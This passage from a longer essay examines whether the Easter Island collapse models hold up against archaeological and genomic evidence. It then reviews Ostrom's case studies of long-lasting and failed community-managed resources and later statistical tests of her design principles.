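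The survey may also have missed gardens, as Stevenson has argued. Modern building and farming have disturbed about 25 square kilometres, most of it in or near the main town, and the program cannot recognise a ploughed-up garden. Davis and colleagues suspect that these losses are limited, because many of the disturbed areas are in places where nobody has found gardens. They also discarded patches smaller than 10 square metres. However, they note that the survey could overstate the area gardened at any one time, because the gardens they found may not all have been in use together.

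### Evidence from fifteen genomes

DNA offers a check that doesn't depend on the survival of charcoal or gardens. The genetic work is also more independent of the other studies because DiNapoli, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo co-wrote both the radiocarbon and the garden papers, and none of them took part in it. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Most of them probably lived in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before the epidemics of the 1860s.

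People in a small population share many recent ancestors, which affects the patterns in their descendants' DNA. Variants that are close together on a chromosome are inherited together for more generations, so the patterns over short and long distances indicate how small the population was at different times. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues used them to reconstruct the effective population size, roughly the number of people contributing to the next generation, over the past 100 generations. It was smallest about 800 years before the people they studied were born, around the time of settlement, and then rose steadily.

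Different population histories can produce the same curve, so the researchers also simulated the islanders' genomes under different assumptions. Every simulated population shrank at settlement. In the 1600s, it then fell to 10 per cent of its size, fell to 50 per cent, or did not fall at all. The real genomes best matched the simulations with no second crash, and were inconsistent with any crash that left half the population or fewer. This is strong evidence against the popular story, in which about 15,000 people dwindled to between 1,500 and 3,000.

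The test is weaker evidence against smaller losses. It would not exclude a fall of a quarter, for example, so Lima and colleagues' declines could still have happened if they were modest. The population in Brander and Taylor's model falls by 62 per cent, which is large enough for the test to detect, but the fall takes four centuries and is not a single crash. The steady rise in the reconstruction is also evidence against such a slow decline, though it is weaker than the simulations' evidence against a sudden crash.

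There is also reason for some caution about the fitted numbers. In the best-fitting simulations, the population grows by less than 0.3 per cent a year. At that rate it would multiply by less than five between 1200 and 1722, so a population of 3,000 in 1722 would imply more than 600 founders. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues warn that effective size does not translate directly into a head count, and they interpret only the shape of the curve.

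They also found that about 10 per cent of the islanders' ancestry was Native American, from mixing between about 1250 and 1430. At least one voyage evidently connected the island, or the ancestors of its people, with the Americas around the time of settlement or soon after, whereas Brander and Taylor treated the island as completely isolated. Occasional contact of this kind would not have done much to relieve a food shortage, however.

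### The collapse after 1722

The catastrophe described in written records of Easter Island happened later than the supposed collapse. According to Marshall, Roggeveen's Dutch sailors shot dead 10 to 12 islanders on their first day ashore. In 1862 the population was still about 3,000. In that year and the next, slave traders from Peru took about a third of the islanders, and the few who returned brought smallpox. By 1877 there were 111 people left, a loss of 96 per cent in fifteen years. Brander and Taylor give these figures in a footnote and say that their model no longer applies in the 1800s, when outsiders intervened.

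In a November newspaper column, *Rapa Nui’s Ruin Wasn’t ‘Ecocide.’ Stop Blaming The Victims*, Eyre (2026) blames the colonisers both for wiping out the population and for persuading the world that the islanders had done it themselves. The first charge is well supported, though it is less clear what happened to the population between 1722 and 1774. Captain Cook estimated about 2,000 people in 1774, a third fewer than the usual figure for 1722, but both numbers come from short visits, and Lima and colleagues say the reasons for any decline in those years are unknown.

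Some modellers have tried to explain an even more drastic history, in which the population peaks and then declines permanently. Wolcott and Conrad, in *Agroecology of an Island Economy*, called the open-access model "inappropriate" for such an island because the model's population settles at a steady level, and they built models that fit a permanent decline better. If the population was still growing when the Dutch arrived, fitting a permanent decline no longer counts in a model's favour.

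### How the forest could go without a famine

The pollen record shows that Easter Island lost its forest, and both sides in the dispute accept that people contributed by clearing and burning land. Lima and colleagues also cite evidence of widespread soil erosion between 1200 and 1650. DiNapoli and colleagues reply that the clearing was gradual and the erosion was not catastrophic.

In Brander and Taylor's equations, a thinner forest means less food for everyone. Evidence suggests that this link was much weaker on the island. DiNapoli and colleagues say there is no sign that palms were an important food, and that the islanders replaced the forest with rock gardens that made the land more productive. Cutting down trees may therefore have increased the harvest.

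Canoes are a second possible link, since people built them from wood and needed them to fish in deep water. But the palm's wood was unsuitable for canoes. Tainter (2006), in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, adds that a canoe came nearly 5 kilometres out to meet the Dutch ships in 1722, far enough to reach deep-sea fish. Bones from rubbish heaps do suggest that catches of dolphins and large fish fell over time. But one high-ranking clan controlled deep-sea fishing, so Tainter thinks most people lost little from the decline.

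Polynesian settlers brought rats to Easter Island, and Tainter reports that the rats had gnawed every palm seed archaeologists had found, so none could have sprouted. He concluded that the forest may have been doomed once the rats arrived and that people merely sped up its loss. Hunt and Lipo similarly argued in 2025 that rats stopped the palms from regenerating while people cleared the land. If so, a limit on cutting would not have saved the forest even if everyone had obeyed it, and the islanders' problem was not mainly one of open access.

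Rats would lower the palms' regeneration rate below the already low rate that Brander and Taylor assumed. In their model, an island whose forest could not regrow at all would support nobody in the long run, yet thousands of people still lived on Easter Island after the forest was gone. The most likely fault is therefore in the equation that makes food depend on the forest, and a better estimate of the palms' growth would not fix it.

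The climate also changed. Sediment from the crater lake at Rano Raraku has gaps between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, which some researchers interpret as a sign that the lake dried out. The Hungarian news story *Új bizonyítékok cáfolják, hogy mi történt valójában a Húsvét-szigeten* (ma.hu, February 2026) reported on newer work by researchers at Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory. Their cores from two other wetlands, Rano Aroi and Rano Kao, contained evidence of a very long drought, to which the islanders adapted while their society changed. DiNapoli and colleagues think that people coped by using groundwater that seeps out along the coast. Drought could also have caused food shortages in some places, so a population decline, even if confirmed, would not by itself be evidence for overshoot.

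### Tainter's search for a confirmed case

Tainter, who later criticised HANDY, reviewed in 2006 whether archaeologists had any firm examples of overshoot and collapse. He defined collapse as a rapid loss of social, political or economic complexity, such as the disappearance of a government and its cities. The geographer Jared Diamond, whose book *Collapse* (2005) used Easter Island as its leading case, also counted a drastic fall in population as collapse. The models predict only the fall in population, and a society can lose its government without losing most of its people, or the reverse.

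Tainter concluded that there was no confirmed archaeological case in which overpopulation or mass consumption had degraded resources and brought a society down. He called Easter Island "equivocal". At the time, he accepted that people had settled the island in the first few centuries AD, that its population had fallen steeply before 1722, and that its political system had collapsed, but he doubted that deforestation was to blame. Later evidence on dates and genomes makes Easter Island a weaker example than he thought.

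Some other famous examples of overshoot are unconvincing for simpler reasons. Writers have blamed the fall of Rome on deforestation, but Roman mints and brickworks kept burning huge amounts of fuel, and forests were growing back in the late empire. Cahokia, a large Native American town near the Mississippi, may have suffered more floods after people cut down the surrounding woods, but rulers who could organise the building of its enormous earthworks could also have moved the town a short distance uphill.

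In other cases, weather played too large a part for the two small models to fit. Brander and Taylor thought their model might also apply to the Chaco Anasazi, who built large stone settlements in what is now the south-western United States and abandoned much of the area after a drought began in the 1130s. The Chacoans had survived equally severe droughts in the previous century, so their larger population by the 1130s may have left them more vulnerable. Tainter classed this as overshoot only in relation to extreme conditions. This form of overshoot is real and arguably the most relevant to farmers, but the models can't represent it because they don't include bad years.

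The Classic Maya of Central America had perhaps 200 people per square kilometre at their peak, and their southern cities declined rapidly from the early ninth century. In older theories, slash-and-burn farming had exhausted the soil. Archaeologists have since found that the Maya farmed intensively and got high yields, though perhaps only with constant labour to control weeds and erosion. The archaeologist Patrick Culbert argued that rulers diverted that labour to monuments and wars. A drought also began around 760 and peaked around 800. Tainter asked whether anyone would discuss overshoot today if Maya rulers had allocated labour better. The evidence does not separate the effects of population, policy and drought.

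Tainter's conclusion that no case is confirmed does not show that none occurred, especially among societies that left few records. He also drew a firm line between population growth and bad decisions by rulers, although rulers often demand more from the land because there are more people to feed. He makes a stronger case that societies usually respond to scarcity by working the land harder or finding substitutes. Hunters wiped out large animals in many parts of the world, for example, and he knew of no collapse that followed. Brander and Taylor's model holds technique fixed, so it leaves out innovations such as the islanders' rock gardens.

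### Salt and taxes in Mesopotamia

Tainter considered two states in ancient and medieval Iraq to be among the best candidates for overshoot. Both depended on irrigation, and too much water on poorly drained land raises the groundwater, which brings salt up to crop roots.

The Third Dynasty of Ur, which ruled from about 2100 to 2000 BC, expanded irrigation and collected heavy taxes. Several centuries earlier, average yields in the region had been 2,030 litres of grain per hectare. Under the dynasty they were 1,134, even though farmers sowed twice as much seed, and by 1700 BC they were 718. Farming a hectare still took the same amount of work, so farmers eventually got about a third as much grain for the same effort. Over the next thousand years or so, the number of settlements fell by 40 per cent.

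The Abbasid Caliphate repeated much of this after AD 750. Peasants owed a fixed tax whatever the harvest, and officials sometimes demanded payment before the crop was in. The irrigation system had become too large for local communities to maintain, so they depended on an increasingly unstable government. Fields turned salty again, peasants revolted, and civil war left the canals without upkeep. The state's revenue fell by 55 per cent between 788 and 915. By the eleventh century the occupied area in parts of Mesopotamia had shrunk by 94 per cent.

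Tainter explained both collapses as failures of feedback. Lower yields should have led the government to ask for less grain. Instead the rulers either didn't learn about the problem or ignored it, and demanded more as the land produced less. In system dynamics terms, a balancing loop had turned into a reinforcing one. The peasants could presumably see the salt in their fields, but the tax was set by officials who did not have to farm the land.

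This reading is hard to reconcile with one of Tainter's later objections to HANDY, that there is no evidence that elite consumption caused ancient societies to collapse. In his own account, the Abbasids taxed heavily to pay for wars and a new capital at Samarra that stretched 35 kilometres along the Tigris. HANDY's mechanism is still different, because its elites multiply until their consumption empties the common store, while the caliphs damaged the land by pressing farmers to overwork it. But a model of an unequal society whose rulers don't see or feel the damage would describe Mesopotamia better than a model of a village where everyone harvests freely.

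The evidence is uncertain in both cases. Marvin Powell, a scholar of Sumerian texts, has disputed how much salt contributed to the fall of Ur, and Tainter noted that political conditions in Iraq had kept archaeologists from collecting better data. Experts also disagree about rainfall. Brander and Taylor cite a study that found no trend over several thousand years, while the sociologist Sing Chew, whose work Tainter reviews, describes a decline between 3100 and 1200 BC.

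### Why excavations say little about rules

The lack of a population crash on Easter Island would not show that the islanders managed their resources well. DiNapoli and colleagues call them resilient, and Davis and colleagues write that they kept their numbers within the island's limits. But a population can stop growing because people agree to have fewer children, because hungry people die young, or because some of them leave, and all of these can produce the same smooth curve of radiocarbon dates. The population may also not have been close to the island's limit.

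Archaeologists can find gardens, gnawed seeds and layers of charcoal, but rules about who may plant, cut or burn usually leave no physical trace. Some of Easter Island's rules are known only from what islanders told later visitors. The high-ranking Miru clan could ban the use of marine resources from May to October, when only nobles were allowed to eat large fish such as tuna, so access to the sea was not entirely open. The ban may have protected the fish, or it may only have protected the nobles' supply, and archaeologists could not tell which from discarded fish bones.

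Tikopia, a tiny island in the Solomon Islands, is the usual example of a society that did limit its population. *Resource Use, Institutions, and Sustainability* (Erickson and Gowdy 2000) compares it with Easter Island. The best evidence comes from the anthropologist Raymond Firth, who lived there in the late 1920s. He learned by asking people that the chiefs urged them to keep their families small, that younger sons often did not marry, and that couples used contraception, abortion and sometimes infanticide. Excavation can show how long people have lived on Tikopia and what they ate, but not when they adopted these customs or how much the customs contributed to the island's stability.

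## Ostrom's case studies: shared resources that lasted and some that failed

Unlike archaeologists, researchers who live among the users of a resource can ask about its rules, and some communities have kept written rules for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) relied mostly on research of this kind.

### How Ostrom assembled the cases

In the 1960s Ostrom had done fieldwork on groundwater near Los Angeles. After joining a National Academy of Sciences panel in 1985, she realised that anthropologists, historians, rural sociologists and others had already written detailed studies of shared resources, often in obscure publications and without citing one another. Colleagues at Indiana University listed nearly 1,000 cases, and the list later approached 5,000. Her group chose a much smaller number in which the researcher had done long fieldwork and described the resource, the users,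 their rules and the results. They recorded these on a standard form so they could compare, say, a Swiss pasture with a Philippine canal. In the book she retells more than a dozen cases, most from other people's fieldwork.

She also limited her cases to scarce, renewable resources that lie within a single country and that between 50 and 15,000 people depend on heavily. The users can harm one another but not outsiders, which excludes most pollution. She compared this choice to the way biologists study a process in the simplest organism that shows it clearly. The drawback is that people who depend so heavily on a small resource have unusually strong reasons to look after it.

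### Cows and hay in Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting found that its families own their fields, gardens and hay meadows privately but share the forest and the high summer pasture, called the alp. Village documents on land go back to 1224, and in 1483 the residents formed an association to regulate the shared land. A 1517 rule, still in force when Netting did his research, forbade anyone to send more cows to the alp than he could feed over the winter.

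This stops families from adding cows freely, as Hardin's herdsman does. A family that wants to graze another cow in summer must first have enough hay to keep it until spring. Enforcement takes little extra work, because the cows all go up together and someone has to count them anyway to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. The official in charge could fine offenders and keep half of the money.

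Families get their timber and firewood in a similarly simple way. The village forester marks the trees to fell. Teams of households cut them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles, and a lottery decides which household gets which pile, so nobody gains by making one pile bigger than the rest.

The winter rule limits the herd only indirectly. It protects the alp if the hay meadows can feed no more cows than the alp can, which depends on how much of each kind of land a village has. The balance evidently held in Törbel, since the land has stayed productive for centuries. The villagers also weeded and manured the alp. Netting warned against treating Törbel as typical of Swiss villages, but reports of overgrazed alps are rare. In some of the reported cases, several villages shared an alp without common rules.

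Two assumptions of the small collapse models did not hold in Törbel. Access to the alp was closed to outsiders, even those who bought land in the village. And while hunger stops population growth in HANDY, Törbel's villagers limited their numbers until the nineteenth century by marrying late or not at all, spacing births widely and emigrating.

Japanese villages had rules that may have had a similar effect. The political scientist Margaret McKean found that villages gave rights in their mountain commons to households, not individuals, so a large family gained nothing extra from the commons. A household also needed the village's permission to split in two. Japan's population grew by only about 0.025 per cent a year between 1721 and 1846, although this doesn't prove that the household rule was the reason.

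### Turns at the water around Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast, depend on canals from the Turia river. In 1435, a group of 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve rules for sharing the water, maintaining the canals and fining offenders. Many of the rules were already old. The irrigated area covers 16,000 hectares, and more than 80 per cent of the farms are smaller than one hectare.

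When water is short, it goes to each side canal in rotation and then to each farm in order, from the head of the canal to the tail. A farmer whose turn comes may take as much as he needs, provided he wastes none, but if his gate is closed when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. The next farmer in line is usually close by and watching, so monitoring takes him almost no effort. In a severe drought, water goes first to the crops in greatest need.

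The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land there himself. He employs guards and settles disputes on the spot. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside a door of the cathedral. Nobody brings a lawyer, and the public watches. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision, which the court announces at once.

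Books of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby town with a very similar system. The historian Thomas Glick found 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. About 200 a year were for trying to get water illegally. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had around 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances in total. That gives a recorded theft rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3 per cent.

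That calculation is somewhat generous, because water is worth stealing mainly when it is scarce, and the rate of theft at those times must have been higher. The same records show one illegal taking a year for every five households, which sounds much less impressive. But the system survived this level of cheating with fines of a few pennies at most, which varied with the offence and probably with what the offender could afford. About two-thirds of offenders paid only one fine in a year.

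Valencia's farmers change how they share the water as the river falls, unlike Brander and Taylor's islanders, whose harvesting effort never changes. However, a river differs from a forest because the water a farmer takes today doesn't reduce next year's flow. The case is strong evidence that people can share something scarce for centuries, but it doesn't help much in judging whether they would protect a resource that regrows slowly.

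### Rebuilding a dam every year in the Philippines

Farmers in the province of Ilocos Norte run irrigation societies called zanjeras, which Spanish priests described as early as 1630. Some began when landless farmers built a canal to a landowner's dry fields in return for the right to farm part of them. Each founder received a share that carried one vote, a portion of the land and a duty to supply labour and materials.

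The layout of the fields prevents a common quarrel between farmers near the water source and farmers at the far end. These societies divide their land into three or more sections, and every member has a plot in each. In a dry year they can leave the section at the far end unwatered, and everyone loses about equally. Officials receive plots at the far end as pay, which gives them a reason to make sure water reaches it.

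Robert Siy studied a federation of nine zanjeras that share a 100-metre dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys the dam every year, sometimes three or four times, and several hundred people spend about a week rebuilding it. In 1980 the federation had 431 shareholders, and each working member owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid labour. Members missed about two of those days on average, an attendance rate of 94 per cent. Five of the nine societies collected every fine for absence, and only one had serious trouble collecting them.

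In the small collapse models, work can only run the resource down, but the zanjeras put about 16,000 days of work a year into maintaining theirs. Siy found that sending more water to the lower societies would raise their harvests without reducing those of the upper ones. But the current division of water roughly follows what the societies contribute. The three that supply 48 per cent of the labour and materials get 55 per cent of the water, and Siy warned that changing the shares would mean renegotiating the work as well.

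### The fishing rota at Alanya

About 100 fishermen work from small boats at Alanya, on the southern coast of Turkey. By the early 1970s they were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade working out a rota, which Fikret Berkes described in 1986. Each September the fishermen list all licence holders and draw lots for named fishing sites, which are spaced so that a net at one site doesn't block fish from reaching the next. Every boat moves one site east each day from September to January, and one site west each day from January to May, so everyone has an equal chance at the migrating fish.

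A fisherman will be at a good site when it is his turn, so he will notice any intruder. The fishermen settled the few violations by talking in the coffeehouse. Owners in the simple fishery models respond to scarcity only by fishing harder or giving up, but these fishermen also took turns at the good sites.

Alanya counts as a lasting system only with reservations. The rota was little more than ten years old when Berkes described it, while the other systems above had lasted for centuries. It also determined where people fished but not how many could fish, and Turkish law did not limit licences.

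### Ending a pumping race near Los Angeles

Nobody knows who proposed or opposed the rules in Törbel or Valencia, but around Los Angeles, Ostrom and her colleague Louis Weschler could attend the meetings and interview the people involved.

The region's groundwater basins are layers of sand and gravel that rain refills at a limited rate, called the safe yield. Landowners above a basin had one kind of legal claim to the water, and cities and water companies that pumped it for use elsewhere had another. Cities and companies could strengthen their claims by pumping openly for years, and landowners could lose theirs by waiting too long to sue. Lawyers therefore advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend the pumping in court later.

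In the Raymond Basin, around Pasadena, pumping exceeded the safe yield from 1913. Pasadena, which pumped as much as all the other users combined, sued them in 1937. In 1943 an expert working for the court reported that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year and that the safe yield was 21,900. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) If the users couldn't agree, a judge would decide who had to pump less, and nobody knew which claims he would favour. Ostrom illustrated the problem with simplified figures, in acre-feet a year:

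| Outcome | Landowners | Cities and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping before the case | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge favours the cities and companies | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

Each group stood to lose heavily if the judge favoured the other, and a long trial would be expensive. Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut in proportion. One of the two signed later, and the judge adopted the agreement in 1944.

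Agreement was harder to reach in the West Basin, on the coast, which had about 500 parties. Seawater was ruining wells near the shore, while users inland thought they were safe. The users formed an association to pay for studies and share the results. They were pumping 90,000 acre-feet a year when the court's expert recommended cutting to 30,000. They settled on about 64,000, under a contract that bound nobody until users with 80 per cent of the rights had signed. It took effect in 1955. The city of Hawthorne refused to join and kept pumping more than its share until a final judgment in 1961. Users of the neighbouring Central Basin, with about 750 well owners, learned from these cases and reached an interim agreement within ten months of going to court.

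Users of the three basins almost always kept to their pumping limits over a combined 107 years. The watermaster, a neutral official body, reports every year how much each user pumps. When the Moneta Water Company repeatedly took too much, the watermaster's staff described its activities over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon complied.

Unlike anyone in World3, these users limited their extraction. However, they took about three decades to do so in both the Raymond and West basins, and long delays are one cause of overshoot in the models. They also had considerable outside help, since courts enforced the agreements and the state paid a third of the cost of the watermaster. The limit in the West Basin was still about twice the safe yield, so users needed more water from elsewhere. In 1959 voters created a district that taxed pumping to buy water for the basins, which an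 isolated society could not have done. The district used some of this water for injection along the coast to keep out seawater.

### Fisheries that failed in Turkey and Sri Lanka

Bodrum, about 400 kilometres west of Alanya, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some fishermen to build trawlers and rarely enforced the law that kept trawlers three miles offshore. The first trawlers made money, and others followed. By 1983 about 400 fishermen worked there, and six groups with different boats and aims, including charter captains and amateurs, were competing for the fish. A cooperative that had tried to mediate no longer existed. The total catch had stayed about the same, but the catch for a given amount of effort had fallen sharply. Fishermen were wasting money and labour, as Gordon predicted, but the damage was much less than the ruin Hardin described.

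In the Bay of Izmir, 1,800 fishermen with 700 small boats and some larger ones supplied a city of more than a million people. The coast guard kept trawlers out, so trawlers did not cause the fishery's failure. Several cooperatives each represented one type of fisherman, and they had no forum where all of them could agree on rules. Ostrom gave several reasons for the failures in Bodrum and Izmir. The groups were large, almost any limit on fishing would have favoured one kind of boat over another, and Turkish law offered no easy way to make a binding agreement.

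Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, is more instructive because it had a rota as ingenious as Alanya's. Its fishermen hauled in nets half a mile long from a beach with room for only two at a time. Each net had a place in a sequence and moved up to the best slot, the first haul of the day on the harbour side. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a dispute about the order, although there were three murders in the village during his stay.

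The rota did not limit the number of nets. Eight equal shares made up a net, so when there were 20 nets, a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If he died and his two sons split the share, each would get 1/320. If one of them instead took a share in a new, twenty-first net, each would get 1/168. Many families could reason the same way. There were 32 nets in 1933, 71 in 1945 and about 100 in 1971, although 20 to 30 were enough to fish the beach. In 1971 the average net went out seven times.

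The fishermen understood what was happening and petitioned officials to enforce a 1933 law that limited nets to the number then in use. Their fourth petition, in 1946, succeeded and slowed the growth in the number of nets for almost two decades. In the mid-1960s, two faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more nets. When other owners tried to leave these out of the sequence, a fight broke out at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. The villagers could agree on a rule, but they had no power to enforce it against neighbours with allies in parliament.

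### Failures that resemble the successes

Groundwater users in the Mojave area of San Bernardino County, north-east of the Los Angeles basins, were under the same state law and tried some of the same remedies. They set up a water agency in 1960, and it went to court in 1966. The area is huge and contains fifteen separate or partly connected basins, but the agency's staff treated it as a single basin with a single shortage. In 1964 the staff called the overuse an "unquestionable fact", but a state report that year found none in two large parts of the area. Users formed no association to discuss such disagreements, and the case stopped in 1974 without setting any limits on pumping.

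In Sri Lanka, the government and foreign donors spent heavily on rebuilding large irrigation systems but got little cooperation from the farmers, even after several changes in administration. An experiment in one large system won farmers' cooperation by organising them from the ground up. Ostrom also described villages on Canada's Atlantic coast that had their own rules for inshore fishing. She feared that uniform national regulations would destroy these rules before anything effective replaced them.

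### The eight design principles

The detailed rules in the lasting systems differed so much that they could not explain why all the systems survived. Ostrom therefore looked for more general features and identified eight design principles, the last of which applies only to larger systems. She called the list speculative and was not yet willing to argue that the principles were necessary for success.

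| Principle | Problem it solves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Outsiders take what members save | Buying land in Törbel gave no right to the alp |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with duties that match benefits | Borrowed rules fit badly, and unequal burdens cause resentment | Zanjeras that do more work generally get more water |
| Most users can help to change the rules | Rules go out of date | Alanya's fishermen revised their rota for a decade |
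| Monitors are users or answer to them | Nobody knows whether others are obeying | Farmers in Valencia watch the neighbour ahead of them |
| Penalties start small and grow | A harsh fine alienates people who slip once, and a small one won't stop habitual offenders | Japanese villages went from small fines up to banishment |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | People interpret the same rule differently | The Thursday water court |
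| Governments respect users' right to organise | Officials overturn local rules | Missing in Mawelle |
| Several levels of organisation | Small groups can't maintain a main dam, and large ones can't run every ditch | Nine zanjeras in one federation |

The fourth and fifth principles bear on why users would police each other, a question her herder games left open. In most of those games an enforcer punishes cheats, but in the villages the users did much of the policing themselves, even though it takes time and benefits everyone else. Ostrom argued that monitoring also benefits the person who does it. Most people will follow a rule as long as they believe that others do and that someone will catch those who don't. A farmer who watches his neighbours learns whether following the rule still makes sense for him.

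On this account a small fine can be enough, because it reminds a generally honest person of the rule and shows them that others would also get caught. The account also explains why some cheating doesn't destroy the system, whereas in some well-known theoretical models a single breach makes everyone stop cooperating for good. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village was secretly cutting wood from the commons and knew that the others were too. They limited what they took, and guards who saw them kept quiet because they thought the problem was temporary. In a different village, during a drought, all the men patrolled the dikes together every night.

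### What surviving cases can prove

Ostrom chose the old systems in the book because they had lasted, so they can't show how often groups succeed. She wrote that the cases "clearly demonstrate the feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of self-government.

For her main argument, Ostrom only had to show that some groups can avoid overuse by themselves. The conventional theory, as she described it in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), predicts that no group can. A few good counterexamples refute that prediction, no matter how many other groups fail.

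The objection is more serious for the design principles. Showing that they help groups succeed requires evidence that failed groups lacked them. Ostrom studied failures partly for this reason, and the failed groups she studied did lack several of the principles. Bodrum and Izmir had no limit on entry and no effective way to settle conflicts, and Mawelle's limit on nets had no reliable support from the government. But the failures are few, and they differ from the successes in other ways. None of the systems that had lasted a century or more is a fishery, and fish are harder to count than cattle. The old systems also developed slowly, while new roads, markets and boats transformed Bodrum and Mawelle within a few decades. The comparison between Los Angeles and the Mojave is fairer because the law was the same. But the Mojave was larger and more complicated, so the lack of a users' association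 may not have been decisive.

Other researchers have found similar rules elsewhere. In *Scarcity, Equity, and Transparency*, Trawick compared successful farmer-run irrigation systems in the Andes with those in Valencia and other places on the Spanish coast, and found that the same set of rules worked well in both regions. This makes it less likely that Ostrom's pattern is peculiar to her cases. But Trawick also compared successful systems, so the result has the same weakness, and Spain ruled the Andes for centuries, so the two regions' rules may not have developed independently.

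### Power and inequality within the group

Critics have also objected that the book plays down power and inequality by treating villagers as equals with a common interest. Ostrom wrote that users in the lasting systems did not differ greatly in property, skills, ethnicity or anything else that could strongly divide them. Some of her own details are hard to reconcile with this claim. In the irrigation system of Alicante, south of Valencia, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares of land to vote in the general assembly and 3.6 to serve on the executive commission, but 63 per cent of the farms were smaller than one hectare. The land requirement for voting also conflicts with her third principle, yet she counted Alicante among the successes.

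Törbel's winter rule lets a family with more hay put more cows on the shared pasture, so it is less even-handed than it looks. Ostrom also reported that grazing rights in the Swiss villages passed to men who owned property there. In Japan, some villages gave almost every household rights in the commons, but others restricted them to a smaller group. Clear boundaries protect a resource by keeping some people out, and Ostrom wrote much less about those people than about the members.

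The criticism that Ostrom ignored power applies mainly to the successful cases, because faction leaders and politicians are central to her account of the failure at Mawelle. If a system lasted for centuries, the resource probably stayed productive and people with influence probably accepted the rules, but the rules may still have been unfair.

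## Comparisons across many communities

Ostrom drew her design principles from a small set of cases, so the patterns she found could be coincidences. Researchers have since reviewed much larger collections of published studies, recording the same facts about each community and counting how often particular rules occur with particular results.

### Do the principles go with success?

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, searched academic databases and Indiana University's library on the commons for work published since Ostrom's book. They found 91 studies relevant to the principles, 31 of which never mentioned them. Two people rated each study's support for the principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score counted when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. The nine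 purely theoretical works were the most critical, averaging 2.33.

A more informative test used 77 cases that these studies described in detail. Cox and colleagues recorded whether the original author reported successful long-term management of the resource or a clear failure, and whether each principle was present. They split three of the eight principles in two, which made eleven, and left an entry blank if the author was vague or silent. These are their counts for the cases with both entries:

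| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
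| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties start small and grow | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government respects the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several levels of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common with each principle than without it, and the link was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level for all but the last principle. Missing data are a problem, though, because only 22 of the 77 cases include usable information on whether benefits matched contributions, and a researcher is more likely to describe how a village shared out the work if that seemed to explain the result.

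The table also can't show which principles matter, because successful systems tend to have many of them at once. A principle that did nothing would still look useful if it usually came with others that worked. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) therefore looked at combinations of principles in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*. They recoded 69 of the same cases, all fisheries, forests or irrigation systems, with three people working on each. Their stricter definition of success also required users to trust each other and avoid serious conflict. By that standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. The successes had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, and the failures had 4.3.

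Baggio and colleagues write that every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded, but their table shows that 86 per cent of irrigation systems and 83 per cent of forests with more than nine principles did. Either the table also includes cases with exactly nine, or a few communities with ten or eleven failed.

Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a list of conditions that are present or absent, to look for the combinations of principles that go with success. The method needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. Eleven principles can be present or absent in 2,048 combinations, so 27 cases can test hardly any of them. The researchers reran the analysis twice, first treating every principle with missing data as absent and then as present, and the combinations changed. The evidence was more consistent for two principles, that rules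 fit local conditions and that benefits match contributions. Both were common in successes and rare in failures, whatever the resource.

They also found that boundaries around the users seemed to matter most for mobile resources such as fish, and that monitoring seemed to matter most for forests and canals. That is plausible, but they had no information for 13 of the 20 fisheries on whether monitors were accountable.

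These results are somewhat circular. Baggio and colleagues judged success partly by whether users had a say in decisions and whether the arrangement was equitable. A say in the rules is itself one of the principles, and equity is close to another. Circularity can't fully explain the results, because Cox and colleagues found a similar pattern when they judged success only by the resource. But the two studies draw on the same case reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

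### Fisheries and forests under shared management

Two other collections come closer to showing how often community management works, which neither of those studies was designed to find out. However, they mostly cover communities that share authority with a government.

Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011), in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, studied 130 co-managed fisheries, which users and governments manage jointly. Using scientific papers, reports by governments and non-government organisations, and interviews, they scored each fishery on eight outcomes, including community empowerment, sustainable catches, more abundant fish and better prices. According to the University of Washington, 40 per cent of the fisheries did well on at least six outcomes, 25 per cent on four or five, 18 per cent on two or three, and 17 per cent on one or none. Fisheries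 with community leaders, strong social cohesion, quotas and protected areas run by the community tended to score highest.

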